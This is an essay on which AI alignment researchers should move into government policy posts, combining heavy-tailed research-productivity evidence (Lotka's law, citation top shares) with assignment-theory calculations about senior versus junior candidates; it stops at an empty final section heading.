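# Heavy-tailed research productivity and which alignment researchers should move into policy

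## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how alignment researchers increasingly work at AI companies and non-profits instead of universities. In many sciences, a small share of the researchers produces a large share of the results, and the same may be true of alignment. Governments want people who understand the field to draft laws on AI, advise officials and test new models. A researcher who takes such a job does less research or none, so the loss to alignment research depends on who moves.

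Suppose two people could fill a technical adviser post in a government office. One has led an alignment research group for ten years, and other groups build on her methods. The other finished a master's degree last year and has published one paper. If the most productive researchers account for most of the field's progress, the field would lose a great deal of research if the group leader left and very little if the newcomer did, which is a reason to send the newcomer. But officials may believe the group leader where they would not believe him, and years of running experiments may have taught her which technical claims are sound. This skill at technical assessment, which comes from doing research and which nobody can fully write down, is called tacit judgment.

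Both arguments can be sound, in which case the answer depends on how large each effect is. *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI*, by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives some support to both. People who work in Washington told the organisation that policy employers eagerly seek people with even a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning. The article adds that people with more experience could be especially useful, but it gives no numbers for either claim.

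The answer also depends on how much a unit of research is worth compared with a unit of influence on policy, on which people in the field disagree. In *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, Ngo traces his dispute with Ben Pace over AI policy careers partly to different views of the bottleneck. Ngo thought a technical solution to AI safety was probable but would need careful oversight, which he gave perhaps an even chance of happening. Pace thought a technical solution was improbable, but expected people to put one into practice well if they found it. Anyone who shares Pace's view will put more value on each month of research that the group leader gives up.

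### The kinds of policy post

A policy post is a job in or close to government that shapes decisions on AI. These posts differ a good deal in who is eligible for them and in how much research the holder can still do.

Legislatures are among the easier places for a junior person to start. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, most staff roles in the US Congress require few formal credentials. Interns spend much of their time answering phones, but a strong performer can rise to an influential policy role in two or three years. Technical people often enter through a fellowship. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes an early-career track into congressional offices for people with two to six years of experience after their first degree, and a senior track for those with eight or more. Years of graduate study count, so a new PhD qualifies. According to TechCongress'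 *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, early-career fellows' duties include researching technology issues, explaining them to members, writing legislation and preparing hearings. The programme warns that fellows rarely get a bill passed during their term.

Advisers in the executive branch usually need more experience. The White House has about 2,000 staff, and most arrive after years in Congress, an agency or a think tank. Federal agencies reward technical expertise but hire slowly, and a fellowship can help applicants get around many of the hiring hurdles. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes one such programme, the Horizon Fellowship, for the 2027 intake. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work and no PhD, and earn a base salary of $78,000. Mid-level fellows have at least three years of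 work or a PhD, and earn $130,000. A new senior level, paying $190,000 and up, is for people with at least twelve years of experience, including extensive leadership. The programme expects them to lead workstreams and advise senior decision-makers. It places junior fellows only in think tanks, not in agencies or Congress.

Posts at government institutes that test AI models are the closest to ordinary research. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce; NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* uses a newer spelling of the name and places the unit directly under the NIST director. AISI's 2026 job notice, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes work that includes running experiments on openly available models, testing whether a model's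 written reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour, and reviewing AI companies' arguments that their systems are safe before release. Research scientists must show "good research taste", meaning they can pick out what matters and avoid dead ends. AISI is open to candidates with a range of experience. Its pay bands run from £65,000 to £145,000, but it expects to fill this post at £85,000 to £95,000, or at £105,000 to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate. If it also provides the opportunities to publish that it promises, a researcher who joins will keep some of her research output and so give up less than she would by moving to a congressional office.

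CAISI recruits technical staff at more than one level too. Its notice for the Frontier Assessment team uses a direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants, citing a severe shortage of candidates at NIST. For the lower grade, CAISI asks for a year of specialised experience and some technical understanding of machine learning or software engineering, according to the version of the notice that lists requirements. For the higher grade, it wants people who have designed research methods and led technical teams. The heads of teams and the director rank above both grades and need to set a research direction, so a beginner is not a realistic candidate for those jobs.

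Think tanks are the most open of all. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, a three-month post in Washington with a $21,000 stipend, has no strict degree requirement. Analysts write proposals and try to get them to the right official at the right time. They work at a distance from decision-makers, and *The US AI policy landscape* calls their influence "lumpy", meaning that it is occasionally very high but mostly sporadic.

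A researcher can also help government without leaving research. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertises a career programme from the organisation behind the Horizon Fellowship, which invites professors who want to do policy projects alongside their research. A leading researcher may therefore be choosing between moving fully into policy and spending a day a week on it, and lost research is a much weaker argument against the second option.

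### What a heavy tail is

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total. Suppose a field's ten researchers together produce 100 units of valuable research in a year. In a thin-tailed field, their outputs might be 14, 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8 and 6. The most productive researcher produces a little more than twice as much as the least productive, and losing any one person reduces the field's output by between 6 and 14 units. In a heavy-tailed field, the outputs might be 50, 15, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The average is still 10, but seven of the ten people fall below it. Losing the top researcher halves the field's output, while losing someone from the middle reduces it by about a twentieth.

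Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* adopts a formal definition based on E[X − x | X > x], the average amount by which people whose output X is above some level x exceed that level. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this average keeps rising with x past some threshold, and light-tailed if it keeps falling. Mathematicians use the exponential distribution, for which the average is constant, as the dividing line. Height is light-tailed, since people taller than two metres exceed two metres by a few centimetres on average, and people taller than 2.1 metres exceed that by less. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since billionaires exceed a billion dollars by far more, on average, than millionaires exceed a million.

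A researcher can establish that output in a field is heavy-tailed in the formal sense and still not know whether the best people matter much. In the online discussion of *How much does performance differ between people*, one reader simulated several log-normal distributions, which tend to arise when many independent factors multiply together. All of them are heavy-tailed by the mathematical test, but the top 1%'s share of the total ranged from about 1.0%, which is almost perfect equality, to 9.5%, depending on the variance. In the positive half of a bell curve, which is thin-tailed by the same test, the top 1% had about 3.5%.

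Daniel and Todd draw the same lesson and recommend using the top share instead, which is the fraction of all output that comes from the most productive 1% or 10% of people. In the heavy-tailed fields they reviewed, the top 1% accounted for between 4% and over 80% of the total. The highest share was for the market value of start-up companies, while the share for citations to scientists was much closer to the low end. In jobs such as cook or mail carrier, the top 1% accounted for 3 to 3.7% of output.

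A top share also depends on who is counted. Counting everyone who ever published a paper includes many people who left after one or two, so the same leading scientists make up a smaller percentage of that group than of people with long careers. A count of alignment researchers could likewise include every short-term fellow or only people with several years in the field. In a field of 500 people, the top 1% is five people, so one departure can change the top share.

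### Looking back and looking ahead

The choice of who should move into policy depends on researchers' ex ante productivity, which is what an observer could have expected of them beforehand. Past output shows their ex post productivity, which is what they turned out to produce. The two can have entirely different distributions. In a lottery, for example, the winnings are extremely unequal, but every ticket has the same value before the draw. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* uses this comparison to argue that a heavy tail has little practical importance if luck produces it.

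Last year, the ten researchers' outputs ranged from 50 down to 1. If luck alone determined who produced the 50, and next year brings a new draw, each researcher has an expected output of 10. Moving last year's top researcher into government would then lose 10 units of expected output, the same as moving the researcher who produced 1. If the top researcher's output came entirely from lasting ability, the loss would be 50. An observer who considers the two explanations equally likely should expect a loss of 30. That observer should still expect the top researcher to produce more than the others, but by a smaller margin than last year.

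Tests of ability might predict output to some degree even if the extreme results come from luck. This could happen if output is the sum of thin-tailed ability and heavy-tailed luck. If output is instead the product of several abilities, such as intelligence, effort and social skill, and an observer can estimate many of them in advance, forecasts of output can also be heavy-tailed. Daniel and Todd consider science the domain with the clearest evidence of this second pattern, but their review left them slightly less confident that very unequal forecasts are common across occupations.

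The past record is also hard to interpret. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, examine when heavy-tailed success among fighter pilots, grant-winning faculty and Olympic athletes reflects runaway dominance and when it reflects a fair chance for skill to accumulate. Scientists tend to cite papers that others already cite, so a slightly better paper can collect many times the citations of its nearest rival. Its citation count then exaggerates how much research the field would lose if the author left.

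### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. For a researcher who takes a policy post, the main part of that cost is forgone research output, which is the research she would have done minus what her colleagues make up. Colleagues can make up a lot, as in Ngo's example of calculus, which the world would have had from Leibniz without Newton. If the star of the ten-person field would have produced 50 units and her colleagues make up 20 of them, the forgone output is 30.

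The newcomer also has an opportunity cost, say 4 units, none of which colleagues would make up. Since one of the two will take the post and the other will stay in research, choosing the star loses 26 more units of research than choosing the newcomer. The gain to weigh against that loss is how much better she would do the job than he would.

The loss to research also lasts as long as the person stays away, and short posts tend to become long ones. More than 90% of Horizon's former fellows went on to full-time roles in policy and government, according to Binghamton University. About a third of TechCongress fellows stay in government, a third go to civil society organisations or think tanks, and a third return to industry, though in more policy-oriented roles. Both programmes select people who want policy careers, so these figures are weak evidence of whether an established scientist on leave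 would come back. But they do suggest that a fellowship of six or twelve months often leads to a change of profession.

### Career stage and productivity rank

Career stage is different from productivity rank, but people who argue about this choice often use "senior" and "top" as if they meant the same thing. A junior researcher is, roughly, still under supervision, while a senior one sets a research direction and supervises others. Productivity rank is where a researcher stands among peers in the value of the research they produce, and it can be high for a junior researcher or low for a senior one.

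| | Top productivity rank | Typical productivity rank |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | Leads work that other groups build on. Large loss of research at once; probably high standing with officials. | Runs a sound group whose results matter less. Small loss of research; often a similar title and as many years of experience. |
| Junior | Has a supervisor, but already does work of unusual value or soon will. Much of the loss falls in later years; little standing yet. | Has a supervisor and does useful, ordinary work. Small loss of research; little standing. |

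Stage and rank tend to go together, because skill grows with practice and some of the less productive people leave the field before they become senior. But the evidence on concentration is about rank, since it compares how much different people produce, while people usually ask the career question in terms of stage. The fellowships also sort applicants by stage, with thresholds of two, three, eight and twelve years. AISI's requirement of research taste and a track record of high-quality work is closer to a test of rank.

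The argument that junior researchers should be the ones to move because output is heavy-tailed therefore also assumes that the senior researcher who might move is one of the few who produce so much. Most senior researchers are not. Little research is lost when a typical senior researcher moves, and she may bring nearly as much credibility as a top one if officials respond more to titles and experience than to the quality of someone's papers. A top-ranked junior researcher is a harder case, because the field loses almost no measurable output when he leaves but may lose thirty years of its best work.

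## Theory: when the senior researcher should take the post

Suppose that the group leader and the newcomer are the only candidates for one post, and that whichever of them does not take it stays in research. If she takes it, the total value is her policy work plus his research. If he takes it, the total is his policy work plus her research. Write P for the value a person would produce in the post in a year, and R for the value of that person's research in a year. She should take the post if

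P(senior) + R(junior) > P(junior) + R(senior)

which is the same as

P(senior) − P(junior) > R(senior) − R(junior).

In words, the gap between them in policy has to be larger than the gap between them in research.

Suppose her research is worth 10 units a year and his is worth 1. These numbers are illustrative, as are nearly all the numbers below. The research values are expected future values, not a record of past output. In a minor post, he might achieve 1 unit a year. Sending her instead of him would lose 9 units of research, so she would have to achieve more than 10 in the post, over ten times what he would, to justify the move. In a far more important post, he might achieve 20. If she is one and a half times as good, she would achieve 30. The total would then be 30 + 1 = 31 if she takes the post and 20 + 10 = 30 if he does. She should take it, even though her advantage is tenfold in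 research and only 50% in policy.

The less she outperforms him, the more important the post has to be:

| The senior's policy value as a multiple of the junior's | She should go if the junior would achieve more than |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 |

The comparison requires measuring research and policy in the same unit, and changing how much policy work is worth relative to research can reverse the result. Someone who values policy work half as much as in the second example would put the two candidates at 15 and 10. The gap between them would then be 5 in policy and 9 in research, so the newcomer should take the post. Ngo and Pace disagreed about whether technical solutions or their adoption would be the bottleneck, so they could agree on everything about the two candidates and still choose different people for the post.

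### Gaps and ratios

Comparative advantage, the usual economic argument for specialisation, compares ratios. In the important post, the newcomer would produce 20 units of policy value for each unit of research he gives up, and the group leader would produce 3, so the newcomer has the comparative advantage in policy. Someone choosing on that basis would send the newcomer, and the total would be 1 unit lower than if the group leader went.

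Ratios do give the right answer when people can divide the work up. Suppose a government wanted 30 units' worth of briefing notes and did not care how many people wrote them. If the group leader wrote them, 10 units of research would be lost. If one and a half newcomers did, only 1.5 would be lost, so the government should use newcomers until none are left. But only one person can hold a post. If the newcomer takes it, the government gets 20 units and has no way to get the other 10.

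Economists call the study of this kind of problem assignment theory. One of its founding papers is Koopmans and Beckmann (1955), *Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities*. James Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”*, presents their problem as matching workers to firms that can each take only one worker. For two workers and two firms, he derives the inequality above and concludes that neither absolute advantage (being better at both jobs) nor comparative advantage settles who should go where.

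One of his examples closely fits this question. The first worker produces 1 unit at one firm and 9 at the other, and the second worker produces 2 and 11. If the first firm represents research and the second policy, the first worker has the comparative advantage in policy, since his ratio of policy output to research output is 9 to 1, against 5.5 to 1 for the second worker. Yet total output is 11 + 1 = 12 when the second worker does policy and the first does research, and only 9 + 2 = 11 when they swap. If the policy firm had room for both, they should both go, for a total of 20.

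Opportunity cost determines the result. Heckman (2022) explains in *Efficiency Units, Elementary Hedonic Models* that placing one worker in a firm keeps the other out. Comparative advantage instead determines the result in the Roy model, where any number of people can enter the same sector. Costrell and Loury (2004) make a similar division in the literature that Sattinger (1993) surveyed in *Assignment models of the distribution of earnings*. They distinguish models in which comparative advantage sorts people into jobs from those in which jobs complement each other in production and those in which workers' preferences determine who takes which job.

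There are policy posts near both extremes. Many junior analyst jobs at think tanks are nearly interchangeable, and if one analyst produces less, a funder can hire another. Ratios are a good guide there, and they strongly favour newcomers. A government testing institute has only one director at a time, so the gap is the right measure for that job.

Heckman also stresses that the best assignment depends on the next best alternative, which may be a third person. Suppose an official from outside alignment research would fill the important post if neither researcher applied. Both researchers would then stay in research, for a total of 11 plus whatever the official achieves. If the official would achieve more than 20, this total exceeds 31, and neither researcher should move. The two-person comparison therefore assumes that one of the researchers is clearly better than the outside applicants.

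Heckman (2023), in *Notes on Roy Models and Generalized Roy Model*, shows that competitive wages can lead workers to the assignment with the highest total output without anyone having to calculate it, provided the wages reflect what each worker produces in each job. In the Roy model, people choose the sector with the highest expected income after costs. But salaries in government and at AI companies are unlikely to track the value of someone's work to AI safety, so researchers who chose this way could easily end up in the wrong jobs.

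### Replacement, promise and length of service

The basic comparison leaves out several things that could change the answer. Each change below is applied separately to the example of the important post, where she would achieve 30, he would achieve 20, and sending her is better by 1.

If colleagues replace 4 of her 10 units of research, the research gap falls from 9 to 5, well below the policy gap of 10. But a group leader may also make her colleagues more productive. If their output fell by 5 units when she left, on top of the loss of her own 10, the research gap would be 14 and the newcomer should take the post.

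The newcomer's research may also be worth more than it looks, because he might become a top researcher. If he has a 5% chance of producing 10 units a year and a 95% chance of producing 1, his expected research value is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 a year, which shrinks the research gap only from 9 to 8.55. Even a 20% chance would raise his expected value only to 2.8. A small chance of becoming a top researcher is therefore a weak reason to keep any one ordinary newcomer in research, but better forecasts of who will succeed would give a strong reason to keep a few of them.

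Either candidate could lose the post before achieving anything. Suppose the research is lost even if the post doesn't work out, for instance because the researcher has already closed her group. If both candidates have the same probability q of keeping the post, the policy gap is 10q, which exceeds 9 only if q is above 90%. If both could return to their old work as soon as they lost the post, the loss of research would shrink in the same proportion as the policy gain, and the risk would not affect the choice.

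The risk may be greater for her, because the most senior posts are often political. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) warns that serving as a political appointee in one administration can hurt a person's chances of working in another run by the opposing party. A civil servant can stay out of party politics. If she had a 60% chance of keeping the post and he had a 90% chance, each would have an expected policy value of 18, and she would have no reason to give up her research.

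Length of service matters only because a researcher may be less productive when she comes back. Otherwise, two years in the post double both gaps, which doesn't change who should go. Suppose that after two years in government the senior researcher works at 80% of her old level for three years while she catches up. That loses another 6 units of research, on top of the 20 lost while she was away. Sending her therefore loses 26 units of research, while sending him would lose 2. Sending her instead of him gains 20 units of policy value, which is less than the research gap of 24, so he should go.

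These terms can offset each other. Suppose colleagues would do 40% of the research she gives up, including the part she loses after her return, and the newcomer's research is worth 1.45 a year. Over two years, the research gap is 2 × (6 − 1.45) + 3.6 = 12.7, where the 3.6 is for her slow return. The policy gap is 20 if the post is secure. If both candidates are equally likely to keep the post, and the research is lost whether or not they keep it, she should go as long as their chance of keeping it is above about 64%. If colleagues would do none of her research, the research gap would be 2 × (10 − 1.45) + 6 = 23.1, which is more than 20, so she shouldn't go even if the post is secure.

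If the move is permanent, the comparison also depends on how many years of research each person has left. If she has 15 years ahead of her at 10 units a year, she gives up 150 units. If he has 30 years ahead of him, his expected loss at the 5% chance is 43.5 units. The two losses are equal when his chance of becoming a top researcher is 44%, and counting the years he would need to become one would raise that threshold. An observer would therefore need to be fairly confident of a student's promise before concluding that his departure would lose as much research as hers.

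### The junior route to a senior post

So far we have assumed that both candidates could get the same post. That is unrealistic for the most influential jobs, since a newcomer would have to work up to them and might never reach them.

By 80,000 Hours' rough estimate, about 200 people would have to start on this route. It thought that at least 20 senior offices in the US government were likely to be involved in decisions on advanced AI, and that each would benefit from someone who knew the subject. It assumed that a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, which is not outlandish. The article uses a simple model in which federal employees in Washington spend an average of 6% of their careers in the Senior Executive Service, the managers just below the political appointees. 80,000 Hours guessed that its readers had a better than 6% chance of promotion into it.

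The organisation acknowledged that the estimate ignores the research the entrants would otherwise have done. If all 200 entrants were junior alignment researchers with an expected research value of 1.45 each, the field would give up 290 units a year to fill 20 senior posts. Moving 20 top researchers straight into those posts would give up 200. The junior route loses more research per post, 14.5 units against 10, because nine of every ten juniors never reach a senior post. If the 5% figure is right, ten of the 200 juniors would have become top researchers had they stayed in research.

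That calculation understates the case for the junior route in some ways. Many of the 200 would be lawyers or policy graduates with no alignment research to give up. The 180 who do not reach the top would still do useful work in lesser posts, and some would return to research. The direct route is also far from certain. Established people can sometimes skip the climb through academia or a think tank, but 80,000 Hours calls the competition for such appointments extreme. But a group leader can keep doing research until she gets an offer, whereas most of the research a junior gives up is lost before he knows whether he will succeed. With the numbers used here, the junior route loses less research per senior post than the direct route only if an entrant's chance of reaching one is above 14.5%.

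The junior may also need time to reach the post. Suppose the senior would achieve 15 units a year in it and the junior 10, so that with equal access the junior should go. If he must first spend eight years in lower posts, achieving 1 unit a year, then over ten years he would achieve 8 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 28 units, or 2.8 a year. The policy gap would be 12.2 a year, which is above the threshold of 9, so she should go. Over twenty years he would achieve 128 units, or 6.4 a year, and the gap of 8.6 would be just under the threshold, so he should go. This assumes that he is certain to get the post and that she would hold it throughout. Allowing for a 10% chance of promotion would make the case for sending him much weaker.

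The less time there is before governments make their main decisions on AI, the stronger the case for people who can take influential posts now. 80,000 Hours makes the related point that a person has to be in a position of influence when the key decisions come up. It adds that officials working their way up to senior posts spend much of their time on matters other than AI, since senior decision-makers have to know about a range of issues.

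Promotion can be quicker in Congress than in the executive branch. 80,000 Hours generally advises against entry-level executive branch jobs because it is so hard to rise from them, and suggests getting a law degree or a relevant master's first. A PhD in a relevant field can also let someone enter at a higher level, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. A doctorate in alignment therefore delays a policy career less than it appears to, because the student produces research for several years and then spends fewer years in lower posts. By the end of the doctorate, it is also easier to judge whether the student would do better to stay in research.

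### If policy impact is heavy-tailed too

The argument for keeping top researchers in research depends on research output being far more unequal than policy impact. Policy impact may be just as unequal, partly because posts differ so much. *The US AI policy landscape* emphasises that specific people in specific places make AI policy, so where someone works matters enormously. As a crude measure, 80,000 Hours divided the discretionary federal budget by the number of people at different levels, and got $4.6 million a year for each federal employee in Washington and $425 million for each political appointee, about ninety times as much. This method counts the same money several times, and budgets are a poor stand-in for influence on AI. But 80,000 Hours guessed that it greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior ones, so the real difference may be larger.

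Assignment theory has a standard way to handle jobs of different sizes. Heckman (2022), in *Notes on “Differential Rents and the Distribution of Earnings”*, describes a model by Sattinger in which each worker has a level of skill, each firm has an amount of capital, and output rises with both. If output is skill multiplied by capital, the most skilled worker should go to the largest firm. The size of a policy post can multiply skill in the same way, so a modest difference in skill is enough to justify moving the group leader if the post is big enough. Suppose the newcomer has a policy skill of 1 and the group leader has 1.5. In posts of size 100, 20 and 5, she would achieve 50, 10 and 2.5 units more than he would. Since the research gap is 9, she should take either of the first two posts and leave the third to him.

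However, Heckman points out in his notes on Koopmans and Beckmann that the assignment problem doesn't require skill and size to multiply. If a skilled person's advantage is smaller in larger jobs, the best match can put the best worker in the smallest firm. Some large policy jobs may be like this for researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) says that technical expertise matters more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional roles, and the organisation's guide to government work describes Washington as a place where networking and status count as well as merit. If technical skill made the group leader only 5% better than the newcomer in the post of size 100, her advantage would be 5 units and she should stay in research.

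People may also differ by more than 50% in what they achieve in the same post. In the online discussion of Daniel and Todd's work on performance, one reader compared writing an economics textbook with running a local landscaping company. Almost nobody buys the tenth-best textbook, so a publisher needs the best author it can find, but a landscaping company can do well without the world's best landscaper. Designing the one safety test that a whole country will use is more like writing the textbook, while answering routine questions from legislators is more like landscaping.

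Heavy-tailed policy impact also makes the policy gap very hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours expects the median person in AI policy to have little social impact and bases its recommendation on the small chance of a very large one. Suppose nearly all the value of a post comes from a single decision worth 1,000 units, and that each year the newcomer has a 2% chance of influencing it and the group leader a 3% chance. Their expected policy values are then 20 and 30, as in the example at the start, so she should take the post. Yet in 97 years out of 100 she would give up 10 units of research for almost no policy impact. Nobody could tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance by watching a few careers, so the choice between them has to rest on judgment about why she would be more influential.

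### If research and policy ability go together

If good researchers also tend to be good at policy, a large research gap usually comes with a policy gap in the same direction. Whether the better researcher should go depends on which gap is larger. Suppose expected policy value rises linearly with research value. The slope is the correlation between the two, multiplied by the standard deviation of policy value and divided by the standard deviation of research value. The better researcher should go if the slope is above 1, because each extra unit of research value then comes with more than one extra unit of expected policy value.

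Even a perfect correlation is therefore not enough to justify moving the senior researcher if research value varies more than policy value. With a correlation of 0.5, policy value would have to be more than twice as spread out as research value. The formula is only a rough guide when both are heavy-tailed, because a few extreme people can dominate any estimate of the spread. But it explains why someone can believe that the best researchers would make the best advisers and still want them to stay in research.

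A weak correlation between performance in research and in policy matters a lot for a researcher near the top. 80,000 Hours suggests that where performance is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, as in scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply expected output several times. If policy is similar, a researcher in the top 1% of alignment who would be at the 80th percentile as an official would be leaving work that few people can do as well for a post that many others could fill about as well.

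The correlation also determines which senior researcher should go. If it is weak, a senior researcher of ordinary productivity may do nearly as well in the post as the group leader. With several candidates for one post, the total is highest when the person with the largest P − R takes it. Here is the important post with a third candidate:

| Candidate | Policy value (P) | Research value (R) | P − R | Total if this person takes the post |
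|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, top productivity rank | 30 | 10 | 20 | 33 |
| Senior, typical productivity rank | 27 | 2 | 25 | 38 |
| Junior, typical productivity rank | 20 | 1 | 19 | 32 |

The typical senior researcher is the best choice by a wide margin, although she is second in both policy and research. The top researcher should take the post instead only if research productivity mattered so much to officials or for the work itself that the difference in policy value between the two was more than 8 units rather than 3.

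## How concentrated research output is: publication and citation records

The examples so far have assumed that a leading researcher's work is worth ten times a newcomer's. For about a century, people have tried to measure how much scientists differ, mostly by counting papers and citations. They agree that a minority of scientists does much of the work, but their estimates of that minority's share depend heavily on what they count and whom they include.

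### Lotka's law and Price's rule

In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many times each author appeared in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*. His count, which Bensman and Smolinsky reconstruct in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016), covered only the 6,891 chemists whose surnames began with A or B. About 58% of them had one paper, and the number with x papers fell roughly in proportion to 1/x², so about a quarter as many had two papers as had one, and about a ninth as many had three. Lotka found nearly the same pattern among 1,325 physicists in a history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions.

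The terms of this inverse-square law, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, add up to about 1.64. Authors with one paper therefore make up 1/1.64, or 61%, of the total, those with two papers 15%, and those with three 7%.

The law works much less well for the most productive authors. It implies that the average number of papers per author is 0.61 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), a sum that grows without limit as terms are added. The share of papers written by the top authors therefore depends on the maximum number of papers one person can write. If that maximum is 30, the top 1% of authors would write about 10% of all papers, compared with about 30% if it is 346.

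Both maximums come from Lotka's data. The most prolific chemist, Emil Abderhalden, had 346 papers, but Lotka fitted his curve only up to 30 because so few people had more. Bensman and Smolinsky object that this cut off the tail, which held 17% of the chemists' papers. Lotka had a reason to treat these people separately, because he credited each joint paper only to its senior author, and Abderhalden's total therefore included work by his junior colleagues.

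The historian of science Derek de Solla Price later proposed that half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors. By this rule, 10 people would write half the papers in a field of 100, and 100 people would write half in a field of 10,000. If the rule were true, a field would depend on a smaller share of its authors as it grew.

The rule fails badly in Lotka's data. It predicts that 83 of the 6,891 chemists, the square root of the total, wrote half the papers. Chemists with more than 30 papers wrote 17% of the total, and adding another 83 people with 30 papers each would raise that to only 28%.

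Price's rule also fails in a much larger dataset. Martin, Ball and colleagues (2013), in *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing*, analysed papers in the *Physical Review* journals from 1893 to 2009. After excluding papers with more than fifty authors, they had about 458,000 papers by 227,000 people. Under Price's rule, 476 of those people would have written half of the papers, the equivalent of about 480 whole papers each. But Martin and colleagues end their plot of papers per author at around 500 because hardly anyone had more, even though the plot counts a joint paper as a full paper for every coauthor.

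Physics output is still very concentrated. Martin and colleagues divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors and found that the top 20% of authors produced about 80% of the output. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone produces the same amount and close to 1 if one person produces everything, was 0.70.

### Power laws and log-normal distributions

Lotka's law is a power law, which means that each doubling of output divides the number of people who reach that level by the same factor. The main alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Under a log-normal, each doubling divides the number of people by a larger factor than the last, so extreme producers are rarer.

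It is hard to tell whether research output follows a log-normal distribution or a power law, because the two differ noticeably only at the extreme top, where there are very few people to count. In a field of 500 people with log-normal output, for example, 27 might be above five times the median and 5 above ten times. A power law that matches those two counts predicts 1 person above twenty times the median and 0.2 above forty times, while the log-normal predicts 0.7 and 0.06.

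Martin and colleagues mention this difficulty when they describe their own data as roughly a power law. 80,000 Hours thinks that log-normal distributions usually fit better, and that many papers make the comparison incorrectly. Lotka plotted his data on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line, and later researchers took a good fit as a sign of a power law. Statisticians now consider that test unreliable, since many other curves look almost straight over a short range.

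If output is log-normal, there is a short formula for the top share:

top share = Φ(σ − z)

σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output, so a larger σ means people's output differs more. Someone is in the top group if their log output is at least z standard deviations above the average, where z is 1.28 for the top 10% and 2.33 for the top 1%. Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula works because weighting people by their output moves the bell curve up by σ standard deviations, and the top group's share of output is the part of the moved curve above z.

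With σ = 1, the top 10% produce 39% of the total, since Φ(1 − 1.28) = Φ(−0.28) ≈ 0.39. The top 1% produce about 9%, since Φ(1 − 2.33) = Φ(−1.33) ≈ 0.09.

| σ | Output at the 99th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 22% | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 39% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33 | 59% | 20% |
| 2 | 105 | 76% | 37% |

If the top 1% produce 9% of the output, each of them produces about nine times the average. So if σ is 1, the ten-to-one ratio in the earlier examples is about right for comparing a top-1% researcher with an average one. It would be far too high if σ were 0.5 and far too low if σ were 2.

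### Top shares in science and elsewhere

Daniel and Todd collected top shares for many occupations in their 2021 review. Some figures are direct counts, while others, including the two for whole scientific careers, come from curves that researchers fitted to the data.

| Measure | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity in companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator | – | over 80% |
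| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction list, authors with at least six weeks | 68% | 46% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, scientists with roughly above-average citations there | 51% | 26% |
| World income, 2005 | 60% | 21% |
| Papers in *Nature*, scientists with at least one full paper's worth of credit | 38% | 14% |
| Citations over a whole career, scientists with long careers | 34% | 7.2% |
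| Papers over a whole career, scientists with long careers | 24% | 4.0% |

Scientists' careers are near the bottom of this list. By these figures, a top-1% scientist writes four times as many papers as the average long-career scientist and receives seven times as many citations.

Daniel and Todd's figure of 3.7% for the share of output produced by the top 1% of cooks looks like a mistake. It would put ordinary jobs close behind science, but it implies that the top 1% produce 3.7 times the average, while another of their tables shows even the best cook in 10,000 producing only 2.2 times as much as the median cook. Assuming a bell curve with the spread they report, the top 1% of cooks would produce about 1.9% of the total, and the top 1% of mail carriers about 1.5%. Science is therefore much more unequal than routine work, even when we count only papers.

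The career figures come from a study of the *Physical Review* by Sinatra and colleagues, who used almost the same data as Martin and colleagues but kept only people who had published at least ten papers over at least twenty years, with no gap longer than five years. Among the 2,887 physicists who remained, the top 20% wrote 39% of the papers, compared with about 80% when everyone is counted. Some of this difference may come from how the two teams divided credit for joint papers, but most of it probably comes from leaving out everyone with a short record in these journals.

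The long-career figure is the better guide for deciding which of two established researchers should move into policy, because both have already stayed in the field. If the choice is between a group leader and a newcomer, the broader figure is closer to what we need. Many newcomers would leave research after a paper or two anyway, and the newcomer's expected output should allow for that.

Sinatra and colleagues' model also suggests why citations are more concentrated than papers. It treats a paper's citations as the product of luck and a factor specific to the scientist. The top 1% of scientists by this factor have 3.1% of its total, and the top 1% by number of papers have 4.0% of all papers, so neither is very unequal. But scientists who are high on both have many highly cited papers, and the top 1% by citations have 7.2% of all citations.

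### What papers and citations measure

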